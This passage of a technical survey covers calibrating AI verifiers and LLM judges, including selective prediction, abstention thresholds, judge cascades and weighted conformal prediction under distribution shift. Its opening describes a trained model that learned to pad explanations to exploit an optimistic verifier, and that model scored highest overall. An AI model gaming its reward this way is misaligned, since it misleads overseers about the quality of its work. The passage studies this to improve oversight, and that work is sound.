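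The constants were fitted to runs that had already finished, so the formula's match with those runs was not a prediction. The replications, which used different software and included a second language model, were a fairer test. In them, the audit predicted the type of failure much better than its size. The sufficiency verifier caused damage in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, and optimistic verifiers again did more harm per update than pessimistic ones. But the damage from the sufficiency verifier ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference.

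A further test used real access policies that the models had not seen in training. The model that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature, and its precision tied for the lowest. Yet it had the highest overall score, 0.779. Citing almost everything happens to score well on these policies, so choosing a model by overall score alone would have selected the damaged one.

The audit worked because it included padded explanations before training had produced any. The energy score and caution can flag an answer as unusual, but they cannot show whether the verifier overrates it. The audit can, if someone knows the true quality of the test texts. Here a program supplied that information. For most tasks, people would have to label the texts and guess which flaws the verifier might reward.

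## An AI judge that declines to rule when unsure

In selective prediction, a verifier gives each verdict a confidence score, and the system accepts the verdict if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Suppose an AI judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers and picks the worse answer in 250 of them, an error rate of 25%. If 400 of its verdicts have a confidence of at least 0.9, and 32 of those are wrong, a threshold of 0.9 gives an answer rate of 40% and an accepted-error rate of 8%. A lower threshold would raise the answer rate, but it would usually raise the accepted-error rate too.

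The trade-off between abstentions and accepted errors depends on how well the confidence score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the accepted-error rate stays at the judge's overall error rate of 25% at every threshold. With a perfect score, the system could abstain only on wrong verdicts. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that even then, a judge with an overall error rate of μ must abstain on at least a share (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) of cases to keep the accepted-error rate at or below α. With μ = 25% and α = 10%, that is about 17% of cases.

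### Showing the judge both orders

AI judges often favour an answer because of its position, for example because it comes first. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, therefore give the judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the judge assigns to answer A in the two orders, and let p be their average. The verdict is A if p is above 0.5 and B if it is below. The measure of doubt is the entropy of p:

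s = −[p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)]

The entropy s is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at about 0.69 when p is 0.5. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 in both orders, s is 0.20. If it gives A 0.95 when A comes first but 0.35 when A comes second, the average p is 0.65 and s is also about 0.65, close to the maximum.

Entropy rises steadily as the averaged probability p approaches 0.5 from either side, so a threshold on entropy accepts exactly the same cases as a threshold on how far p is from 0.5. A judge that contradicts itself (0.95 and 0.35) also gets the same score as one that leans mildly towards A both times (0.65 and 0.65).

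Badshah and colleagues tested the score on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as the judge, the score separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.685, compared with 0.658 for the probability from a single order. The expected calibration error fell from 0.239 to 0.143. The judge's stated numerical confidence had an AUROC of 0.497, about the same as chance.

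### How many errors a threshold may let through

A threshold can look safe on a calibration set by luck, so SCOPE requires a margin. On the calibration set, the accepted verdicts must satisfy

errors − α × accepted cases ≤ −1

The condition comes from *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), a method for deciding which of a model's answers to accept. Each right verdict lowers the left side by α, and each wrong one raises it by 1 − α. The margin of 1 is meant to absorb a new case, which can add at most 1 − α. With α = 0.10, the condition allows up to 9 errors in 100 accepted cases and requires at least 10 accepted cases even when there are no errors. SCOPE picks the passing threshold that accepts the most cases.

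*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a stricter test. For each threshold, it computes an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted verdicts, and the threshold passes if the bound is at most α. The bound is the highest error rate that would still give a probability of at least δ of seeing as few errors as were observed. Suppose α and δ are both 0.10 and no accepted verdict in the calibration set is wrong. A judge with a true error rate of 10% would get 21 verdicts in a row right with probability 0.9²¹, or 10.9%, and 22 in a row with probability 9.8%, so the threshold needs at least 22 accepted cases to pass.

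| Accepted calibration cases | Errors SCOPE allows | Errors Trust or Escalate allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | too few cases to pass |
| 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 87 |

SCOPE guarantees that the error rate among accepted judgments is at most α on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Suppose α is 10%, half of those sets lead to a threshold with 5% errors and the other half to one with 15%, and the judge answers equally often under both. The average is 10%, so the guarantee holds, but a developer who calibrates once has an even chance of getting the threshold with 15% errors. The stricter test in Trust or Escalate instead guarantees an error rate of at most α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets.

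The second guarantee does not imply the first. Suppose 90% of calibration sets lead to a 9% error rate and the other 10% lead to a 30% error rate. Trust or Escalate's guarantee then holds at δ = 0.10, but the average error rate is 11.1%.

Like conformal coverage, both guarantees can hold overall and still fail on hard questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) proposes a separate threshold for each group of questions, with δ divided among the groups. With five groups, each would need 38 accepted cases without an error, compared with 22 in total for a single shared threshold.

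### The gap in SCOPE's proof

Accepting more cases can raise or lower SCOPE's sum. With α = 0.10, ten right verdicts bring it to −1. If the next verdict is wrong, the sum rises to −0.1, and the condition fails until nine more right verdicts bring the sum back to −1. SCOPE therefore has to check every threshold, and each check is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck.

The proof does not account for this search. According to the proof, the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, so the new case's expected contribution to the sum equals the average contribution of all n + 1 cases at the chosen threshold. But only the calibration cases determined that threshold. Swapping one of them with the new case could change it, so this equality need not hold. The proof in *LEC* relies on the same step.

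The promise can fail when a judge's confidence has nothing to do with whether it is right. Suppose such a judge is wrong 12% of the time. In 28% of calibration sets, its ten most confident verdicts will all be right, which is enough for some threshold to pass at α = 0.10. The judge will then get 12% of the new cases it accepts wrong, because its error rate is the same at every threshold. Calibration sets in which no threshold passes produce no accepted verdicts, so the accepted-error rate stays at 12%, above the 10% limit. If the judge were wrong half the time, a threshold would pass far less often, but half of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

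*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also gives an exact counterexample to the rule. Three of its authors co-wrote *LEC*.

Trust or Escalate avoids the problem by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. It can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which has probability at most δ. The starting threshold must accept enough cases for the test to pass.

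How far SCOPE's rule can miss its target depends on how stable the threshold is. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyses a nearly identical rule without the margin of 1. Let K be the largest number of places by which the threshold moves, in the ranking of cases by confidence, when one case is removed from the data. Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that the resulting bound has to be divided by the answer rate r, which gives

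excess error ≤ 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] ÷ ((n + 1) · r)

With α = 0.10, 1,000 calibration cases, an average K of 5 and an answer rate of 25%, the accepted-error rate could exceed the limit by up to 3.6 percentage points. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the confidence score ranks cases well.

A bound that makes no assumption about ranking is much weaker. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) allows for an excess loss of 0.056 when a developer tries 100 thresholds on 1,000 cases. If the judge rules on 25% of cases, that excess could add more than 20 percentage points to its error rate on those cases.

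Wang, Ye and colleagues propose a fix that searches only thresholds slightly looser than one already shown to be safe on separate data. Suppose the safe threshold accepts 40% of cases with 5% errors. With α = 0.10 and 1,000 further calibration cases, the less conservative of their two rules can loosen the threshold to accept at most 20 more calibration cases, which raises the answer rate to about 42%.

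### SCOPE's results

Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 pairs from each of three sets of human preferences. They calibrated on a random half of each set, tested on the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives average results on MT-Bench at α = 0.10 for the smallest and largest of their four judges.

| Rule | Qwen-7B: answer rate | Qwen-7B: accepted errors | Llama-70B: answer rate | Llama-70B: accepted errors |
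|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 26.9% | 100% | 24.5% |
| Accept if confidence is at least 90% | 90.7% | 25.1% | 80.9% | 18.4% |
| Match 10% errors on the calibration set | 10.2% | 11.6% | 39.6% | 10.2% |
| SCOPE | 24.6% | 9.7% | 54.3% | 9.8% |

Using the judge's stated confidence without adjustment hardly helped, because the small judge's confidence was at least 90% for most of its verdicts. A threshold chosen to give 10% errors on the calibration set, without a margin, also let errors exceed the limit, and by more with Qwen-14B, where they reached 12.4%.

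The comparison does not isolate the margin's effect, because the two simpler threshold rules also used a different confidence score, the probability from a single order. Given the same scores, a rule without the margin would accept at least as many cases as SCOPE, so SCOPE's higher answer rate must come from its better confidence score.

The score is still far from perfect. Using both orders reduces Qwen-7B's overall error rate only slightly, to 26.2%. A score that perfectly separated correct rulings from wrong ones would let Qwen-7B reach 10% by abstaining on 18% of cases, but SCOPE abstained on 75%. At the stricter limit of α = 0.05, Qwen-7B ruled on only 1.8% of cases.

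SCOPE's average error rate stayed below the limit with every judge and dataset. This is evidence that the rule works when the scores rank cases reasonably well, even though the proof has a gap. But an average of 9.7% is weak evidence about any single calibration. Each test half contained about 250 accepted cases, so sampling alone would make the measured error rate vary by about 2 percentage points, and many individual splits probably exceeded 10%.

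The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, which is true by construction for random halves of one dataset. Badshah and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation because new benchmarks, different prompts or strategic behaviour by the models being evaluated could weaken the guarantee.

### A cascade of judges

When a weaker judge is unsure, a system can defer to a stronger one instead of abstaining. Jung and colleagues built a cascade of three judges: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each judge rules if its confidence reaches its own threshold and otherwise passes the case on. If GPT-4 is also unsure, the system abstains. Each judge's threshold is set using the calibration cases that the earlier judges passed on, so that the judge's error rate on the cases it accepts has at most a δ/3 chance of exceeding α. The chance that any of the three error rates exceeds α is then at most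 δ. The cascade's error rate on accepted cases is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays within α whenever they all do.

Jung and colleagues estimate the judge's confidence by simulating a panel of annotators. They prompt the judge five times, each time with five examples of a different person's preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this cut GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with random labels instead of real preferences produced most of the same improvement, lowering the error to 0.113. Real labels mattered more on summaries of Reddit posts, where the error fell from 0.196 to 0.079 with random labels and to 0.039 with real ones.

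They then calibrated the cascade on 500 cases from ChatArena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, with a target of 85% agreement with people and δ = 0.10. Over 1,000 random splits, the cascade, whose thresholds were set to bound the error, met the target in 91.0% of runs and ruled on 63.2% of cases. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold that only matched the target on the calibration set, met the target in 54.4% of runs and ruled on 60.9% of cases.

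GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts, but using five prompts per judge made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one prompt per judge, the cascade cost about a third less than GPT-4 alone and still met the target in 90.3% of runs.

*Trust or Escalate* includes one test of distribution shift. Jung and colleagues randomly divided the chatbots in ChatArena into two groups, calibrated on answers from one group and tested on answers from the other. At every target from 70% to 90% agreement, the cascade met the target in more than 90% of 1,000 such splits. It ruled on 55.4% of cases at the 85% target and 31.8% at the 90% target.

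This is a mild shift, because the questions and human preferences still came from the same collection and nobody had optimised the answers against the judges. The chatbots were also divided at random, so the new ones were as likely to be weaker than the old ones as stronger. In deployment, the shift tends to be towards newer and stronger models, and Singh and colleagues' judges lost accuracy under that kind of shift. Using the threshold on a different task would be an even larger change.

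When several people labelled the same ChatArena pairs, an average of 90.2% sided with the majority on pairs the cascade ruled on, but only 81.5% on pairs where it abstained. Part of the judges' uncertainty therefore reflected real disagreement among people, which even a stronger judge cannot resolve.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tries to separate disagreement among human labelers from the judge's lack of knowledge, which more labels can reduce. The test used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people, and sent a tenth of the pairs for further labels. Choosing the pairs where the judge seemed to lack knowledge removed 83% more error than choosing those with the most total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, so the experiment does not show that the more elaborate estimate is needed.

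### Searching the web before abstaining

When a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, looking the fact up may help. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply this idea to factual questions. Their judge marks a single answer as right or wrong, whereas SCOPE and Trust or Escalate choose between two answers, as did all earlier guarantee methods for AI judges according to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026). The procedure has three steps:

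- The judge marks the answer without outside help. If the entropy of its verdict is at most t₁, the system accepts the verdict.
- Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the entropy is now at most t₂, it accepts the new verdict.
- Otherwise, it abstains and flags the case for a person.

Badshah and colleagues set the thresholds by trying every pair of values that occurs in the calibration set. Among the pairs that keep the same kind of upper bound as in *Trust or Escalate*, with δ = 0.05, at or below α, they choose the one that accepts the most cases. They tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four question-answering benchmarks. The table shows answer rates at α = 0.20 when Qwen3-8B judges its own answers. The last column uses a stricter calibration that accounts for the search over thresholds.

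| Benchmark | Without search | With search | With search, stricter calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

Other judges gained too. Llama-3.1-8B went from 40% to 85% on HotpotQA, and Qwen3-4B from 4% to 100% on PopQA. The average accepted-error rate stayed within the limit for all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and benchmark.

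Much of the gain came from more accurate verdicts rather than better decisions about when to abstain. On PopQA, search results raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 44% to 88%. This put its error rate below 20%, so it did not need to abstain. Search sometimes made the judge less certain, increasing the entropy on 14–29% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

On HotpotQA, most of the gain occurred even without search results. When Badshah and colleagues used the second prompt but left the space for search results empty, the answer rate rose from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% with real results. The new wording evidently changed the judge's confidence a great deal. However, the paper's text gives the answer rate without retrieval as 7% or less, which contradicts the 57% in its table.

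The guarantee has the same weakness as SCOPE's. The upper bound is valid for a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the method picks the pair that performs best on the calibration cases, and 1,000 cases can yield up to a million pairs. The stricter calibration divides δ by the number of pairs, which restores the guarantee but cuts the answer rate on NQ-Open from 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues argue that this correction is far too strict because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, which is plausible, but they do not prove a guarantee for the higher answer rates. Testing pairs in an order fixed in advance and stopping at the first failure, as Trust or Escalate does with single thresholds, would avoid the correction.

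The error limit also depends on how verdicts are labelled as correct, because the method limits disagreement with the labels, even where those labels are wrong. In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter language model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer. When the researchers instead required an exact match with the reference, the answer rate of Qwen3-14B on NQ-Open at α = 0.15 fell from 56% to zero.

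Search results change over time, so Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later, keeping the same questions, answers and judge. Fewer than half of the pages were the same. With the old thresholds, the accepted-error rate stayed within every limit they tested, and on HotpotQA at α = 0.20 the answer rate fell only from 74% to 72%. They advise recalibrating if the task, the answering model or the judge changes.

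## Reweighting old calibration data to match new data

Recalibrating a verifier takes new labels, but a developer who has only unlabelled new cases can still correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to the old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) applies this weighting to conformal prediction.

The weight of an input x is the density ratio:

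w(x) = frequency of x in the target data ÷ frequency of x in the source data

In the earlier example, a reward model predicts an expert's grade for an answer. If hard questions rise from a third of the data to 60%, each hard question gets a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.333 = 1.8, and each easy question gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.667 = 0.6. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so 3 and 1 work equally well.

### The weighted threshold

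In ordinary conformal prediction, the new error is equally likely to take any place among the n + 1 errors. Covariate shift makes some places likelier than others. To see by how much, mix the n calibration cases with the new one, forget which is which, and ask how likely each case is to be the new one. Every possible assignment puts n cases in the source and one in the target. Moving case i from the source to the target multiplies its probability by w(xᵢ), and the label adds no further factor because its relation to the input has not changed. Therefore

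P(case i is the new one) = w(xᵢ) ÷ (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁))

Tibshirani and colleagues call such data weighted exchangeable. If all the weights are equal, each case has a chance of 1/(n + 1), as before.

For coverage of 1 − α, the errors at or below the threshold must carry at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. The new case's weight counts towards the total, but its error is still unknown. The method treats that error as infinite, which can only raise the threshold. The steps are:

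- Find w(x) for every calibration case and for the new case.
- Add up all these weights and multiply the total by 1 − α.
- Starting from the smallest calibration error, add up the calibration weights until the sum reaches that figure.
- Use the error at that point as the threshold. If the sum never reaches the figure, the threshold is infinite.

In the earlier example, the nine errors ran from 0.05 to 0.45 and α was 0.2. If the three largest errors come from hard questions, each with a weight of 3, and the other six come from easy questions, each with a weight of 1, the calibration weights add up to 15.

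| Weights | Total weight | 80% of the total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.40 |
| As above, new case has weight 3 | 18 | 14.4 | 0.45 |
| As above, new case has weight 6 | 21 | 16.8 | infinite |

When the new question is hard, the errors up to 0.40 carry a weight of only 12, so the threshold rises to 0.45. An answer with a predicted grade of 0.55 then gets an interval of 0.10 to 1.00 instead of 0.15 to 0.95.

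The third row might be a geometry proof, if proofs have become even more common. The nine calibration errors together carry too little weight, so the interval covers the whole grading scale, which is the method's signal to abstain. This happens whenever the new case's weight exceeds α ÷ (1 − α) times the total calibration weight. Here that threshold is 0.25 × 15 = 3.75.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the data to make some conditions more common and repeated the experiment over 5,000 random splits, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average. Weighting with the true density ratio raised this to 90.8%.

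### Effective sample size

Unequal weights leave the threshold dependent on fewer cases. A common rule of thumb for how many is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

For the nine errors, this is 15² ÷ (6 × 1 + 3 × 9) = 225 ÷ 33, or about 6.8. It would be 9 with equal weights and close to 1 if one case had nearly all the weight.

In the wing experiment, coverage varied more from split to split after reweighting. Tibshirani and colleagues then ran ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data, using only as many calibration cases as the effective sample size formula gave. Coverage varied by almost the same amount, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation. A developer can compute the effective sample size before collecting any new labels. If 1,000 calibration cases have an effective size of 30, the average guarantee may still hold,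 but coverage from any single calibration could be far from the target.

### Estimating the weights

In practice nobody hands the developer the density ratio. The usual way to estimate it is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which takes no correctness labels. If p(x) is the classifier's probability that x comes from the target data, then

w(x) = p(x) ÷ (1 − p(x))

up to a constant that depends on the sizes of the two samples and cancels out. A probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and 0.75 gives 3. In the wing experiment, weights from two such classifiers both gave average coverage of 91.0%.

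When p(x) is near 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the weight. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99. One of the two classifiers in the wing experiment sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Some of the intervals computed with its weights were still much longer than those computed with the other classifier's.

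Those data had only five input variables. Text has far more, and a classifier can often separate two collections of text by details unrelated to the verifier's errors. If a new model ends every answer with "I hope this helps", a classifier that learns the phrase might give every new answer a probability of 0.99 and every old one 0.01. A thousand old answers then have a combined weight of about 10, while each new answer has a weight of 99. Every interval is therefore infinite, even though the verifier may be as accurate as before.

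Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, worked out what errors in the weights cost. If ŵ is the estimated weight, and both sets of weights average 1 over the source data, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E|ŵ(x) − w(x)|

where E is the average over source inputs. In the example with hard and easy questions, the true weights are 1.8 and 0.6. A developer who believes that hard questions make up 50% of the new data, when the true figure is 60%, would use 1.5 and 0.75. The average error is ⅓ × 0.3 + ⅔ × 0.15 = 0.2, and half of that is 0.1, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 80% to 70%. This is a worst case, and actual coverage may be higher. But the formula contains the true weights, so a developer cannot use it to check how good an estimate is.

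Lei and Candès also show that, with enough data, coverage is approximately right even with the wrong weights, if the model accurately predicts the range in which the outcome will fall. The conformal adjustment is then close to zero however the calibration cases are weighted. But in a new environment, we don't know whether a verifier's predictions are accurate.

### Matching judgments instead of text

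A classifier given only information relevant to the verifier's errors cannot rely on a stock phrase. In *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure of earlier methods on text to "information overload". Their method, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference, turns each input into a small set of features, Z, that explain the judge's errors, and computes the weights from Z alone. They report that when the model, its way of responding or the topic changed, coverage was closer to its target than with other calibration methods.

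*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to reinforcement learning. It builds on GRPO, a training method in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns by comparing their rewards, but uses an interval for each reward instead of a single number. As training changes the model, its answers drift away from the calibration set, so the intervals need updating.

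Their main experiment used 1,024 maths problems with known answers and 1,024 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, without their answers. After a warm-up on the maths problems, the procedure was:

- The model writes eight answers to each of 256 maths problems kept out of its training.
- A small language model acts as a fixed judge and rates each answer on five features. Three are whether it can verify the answer, whether the reasoning supports the answer, and whether the response meets the task's requirements. The other two measure how many of the eight responses agree with the answer, and whether it has more support than any alternative.
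- A simple predictor learns from 160 of the problems to estimate from these features whether an answer is correct. Its errors on the other 96 form the calibration set, which stays fixed.
- At each update on unlabelled questions, the current model writes 768 new answers to a separate set of MMLU-Pro questions. A classifier learns to tell their features from the old ones, which gives new weights.
- Weighted conformal prediction turns each prediction into an interval. An infinite threshold gives the full range from 0 to 1.

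Each feature is 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are at most 243 combinations, which makes the classifier's task far easier than with raw text. Lee and colleagues also cap the weights at their 95th percentile.

The features suffice only if every combination of them in the new data also occurs in the old data, and answers with the same features are equally likely to be correct in both. The second condition can fail even under covariate shift in the text. Suppose that among answers the judge gives top marks, 95% of those to routine questions and 50% of those to tricky ones are correct. If the share of these answers that are to tricky questions rises from 20% to 80%, the share that are correct falls from 86% to 59%, even though nothing about any particular question has changed. Adding a feature for trickiness would solve this but make the weights harder to estimate.

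The second condition may not hold in this experiment. The calibration answers are about maths, while the new ones cover many subjects. Eight wrong answers are also more likely to agree on a multiple-choice question than on an open maths problem, so agreement may be weaker evidence of correctness. Training could weaken it further, since the model can earn a higher reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

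### How Range-GRPO uses the intervals, and its results

Range-GRPO compares the answers to a question in pairs. Let c be the midpoint of an answer's interval and h half its width. With G answers, the signal for answer i is

Aᵢ = (1/G) × sum over the other answers j of (cᵢ − cⱼ) × λ ÷ (hᵢ + hⱼ + λ)

A positive signal makes the answer more likely in future. Wide intervals reduce a comparison's influence. The size of this reduction depends on λ, which was 1 in the main experiment. If all the intervals shrink to points, the formula gives each answer's reward minus the group average.

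Lee and colleagues give an example with seven correct answers and one wrong one. One correct answer had a wide interval, from 0.48 to 1, with a midpoint just below the group average. Using midpoints alone would have discouraged this answer, but Range-GRPO encouraged it. The difference is small, since the formula moves the signal only from about −0.002 to +0.003.

The formula also treats an answer whose interval covers the full range as having a reward of 0.5, instead of abstaining. With λ = 1, a comparison between this answer and one whose reward is known precisely keeps two thirds of its weight. An answer about which the calibration data contain no information therefore loses to one with a known reward of 0.9.

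TraPO selects unlabelled questions whose training patterns resemble those of labelled ones. Its main results are average scores on maths tests and tests of other subjects. UARM uses the width of conformal intervals to scale the training signal but does not correct the intervals for distribution shift.

| Training method | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| TraPO | 40.6 | 52.9 |
| UARM | 39.1 | 50.0 |
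| Range-GRPO | 42.7 | 56.6 |
| Labels for all 2,048 questions | 41.9 | 57.8 |

Range-GRPO performed nearly as well as training with twice as many labels. But the results for TraPO, UARM and Range-GRPO come from one training run each, and Range-GRPO used three times UARM's learning rate and a different reward predictor. The comparison therefore does not show how much correcting for shift helped.

Lee and colleagues measured coverage only in a toy task, where a small model learns to pick the right word out of ten. Coverage was 93.1% against a target of 90%, with an average interval width of 0.36. Range-GRPO was 39.4% accurate, compared with 31.8% for the best alternative, although accuracy varied a lot between each method's three runs. All the methods used the same reweighted intervals, so the gain in accuracy comes from the pairwise formula rather than the weights. They did not measure whether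 the intervals stayed valid when a large model moved from maths to other subjects.

### Embeddings and a cap on the new case's weight

A sentence embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It keeps more of the original information than five features do. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) represent each question by an embedding of 384 numbers and train a classifier on these embeddings to estimate the weights.

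With that many numbers, a new case can still get a far larger weight than any old one, which makes its interval infinite. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the new case's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so a whole batch of questions shares one threshold. In the nine-error example, the largest weight is 3 and every new case gets a threshold of 0.45, including the geometry proof whose threshold was infinite before.

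This change is cautious for a new case whose true weight is 3 or less, because it can only raise the threshold. For the geometry proof, it lowers the threshold and so removes the signal to abstain where the calibration data are thinnest. The threshold can still be infinite if a few calibration cases carry most of the weight. Lin and colleagues prove bounds which imply that, with a 90% target, the threshold is always infinite when the effective sample size is below 9 and never infinite when it is 81 or more.

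Their coverage guarantee builds on *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022), which allows weights that do not come from a density ratio. Coverage is at least 1 − α minus a gap, which is small if the calibration cases with large weights have errors distributed like those of the new case. A simpler version of the bound uses the distance between embeddings and assumes that questions with similar embeddings have similar errors. Without target labels, a developer cannot measure the gap or check the assumption.

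Lin and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. Each question got a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. For several models, ordinary conformal prediction missed this target on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised every model's median coverage, with modestly larger sets. The models answered the questions themselves instead of judging answers, but the method works for any model that scores a list of possible labels.

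The gains were largest where ordinary conformal prediction had the lowest coverage. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method responds to the shift and does not just enlarge every set. The evidence is weak, because enlarging every set would have a similar effect. Coverage of 98% can rise by at most 2 percentage points, while coverage of 70% can rise by up to 30. A better test would compare the method with ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter coverage target, chosen so that both give sets of the same average size.

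### Allowing for uncertain traffic shares

*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) includes this comparison. The method divides inputs into a few groups, such as types of question, and weights each input by its group's share of the target data divided by that group's share of the source data. It also accounts for the uncertainty in estimating these shares from limited samples.

If 40 of 120 source questions and 72 of 120 target questions are hard, the estimated weight is 60% ÷ 33.3% = 1.8. But the 95% confidence intervals run from about 25% to 43% for the source share and from 51% to 69% for the target share, so the weight could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.8. CS-WCP uses somewhat wider intervals so that they are likely to contain all the groups' shares at once. It keeps a label in the set if at least one combination of weights within these ranges would keep it. One simple calculation per label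 finds which end of each group's range favours keeping that label.

The guarantee is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − δ − τ − κ

where δ is the chance that some share lies outside its interval, τ measures how much the mix of inputs changes within groups, and κ measures conditional shift. The developer chooses δ. Unlabelled data cannot put an upper limit on τ or κ without further assumptions.

Shihab and Afrin tested eight small open-weight models as judges of whether an answer was right. The conformal set contained "right", "wrong" or both, and a set with both labels amounts to abstaining. They constructed 336 shifts by changing the proportions of three sources of answers, with no weight above 3. Another 336 shifts were natural. For these, they calibrated on one task and tested on another, using three groups found by a clustering algorithm. The table shows average coverage, average set size and the number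 of shifts with measured coverage below 90%.

| Method | Constructed: coverage | Size | Below 90% | Natural: coverage | Size | Below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 90% target | 95.4% | 1.65 | 44 | 88.2% | 1.61 | 128 |
| Estimated shares at face value | 96.4% | 1.70 | 28 | 95.1% | 1.84 | 59 |
| CS-WCP | 97.3% | 1.74 | 13 | 96.2% | 1.87 | 48 |
| Ordinary, 92.5% target | 97.1% | 1.74 | 16 | 89.8% | 1.65 | 110 |
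| Ordinary, 98% target | 99.1% | 1.86 | 1 | 97.1% | 1.88 | 31 |

CS-WCP had fewer failures than ordinary conformal prediction at the same target, but ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter target achieved almost the same result without weights. On the constructed shifts, a 92.5% target gave sets of the same average size as CS-WCP's, with 16 failures instead of 13. On the natural shifts, a 98% target gave sets of nearly the same size and fewer failures than CS-WCP. However, a developer would not know in advance which stricter target to choose, and the right one differed between the two tests. CS-WCP uses the sample sizes to determine how conservative its sets are, without target labels.

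Despite the high coverage, the average set size of 1.87 means that the judges gave a single verdict on only about 13% of the natural cases. CS-WCP missed the correct verdict in 3.8% of cases, and nearly all of these misses must have come from single verdicts, so about 29% of the single verdicts were wrong. For ordinary conformal prediction, the same calculation gives 11.8% ÷ 39%, or about 30%. CS-WCP raised coverage by abstaining more often, but the error rate among accepted verdicts hardly changed. Someone who acts on the verdicts needs a method that limits this error rate directly, as SCOPE and *Trust or Escalate* try to do.

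Some of the natural shifts clearly broke the assumptions. Shihab and Afrin used 120 labelled cases from the source and 120 from the target to compute a lower bound on τ + κ. The bound was above zero in 16 of the 336 shifts and reached 0.074 in one, which alone could cut the guarantee by more than 7 percentage points. The assumptions may fail even where the bound is zero, since 120 cases from each may be too few to reveal a violation.

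### When a verifier's choices produce the new data

Under ordinary covariate shift, the target distribution does not depend on which calibration cases the developer drew, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) emphasises. This condition often fails for learned models because their outputs influence which inputs they receive next. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. Its main example is a model that is trained on measured proteins and then proposes new ones with a desired property. Different measurements would have produced a different model, which would have proposed different proteins.

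This undermines the derivation of the weights. Treating case i as the new one removes it from the training data, which changes the model and therefore the distribution of proteins it proposes. The weight of case i must therefore reflect the proteins the model would have proposed if it had been trained on the other cases. The paper extends conformal prediction to use such weights and proves that it remains valid for any regression model. In general, calculating the weights requires refitting the model for each choice of which case is new, which is impractical for a language model that takes hours to train.

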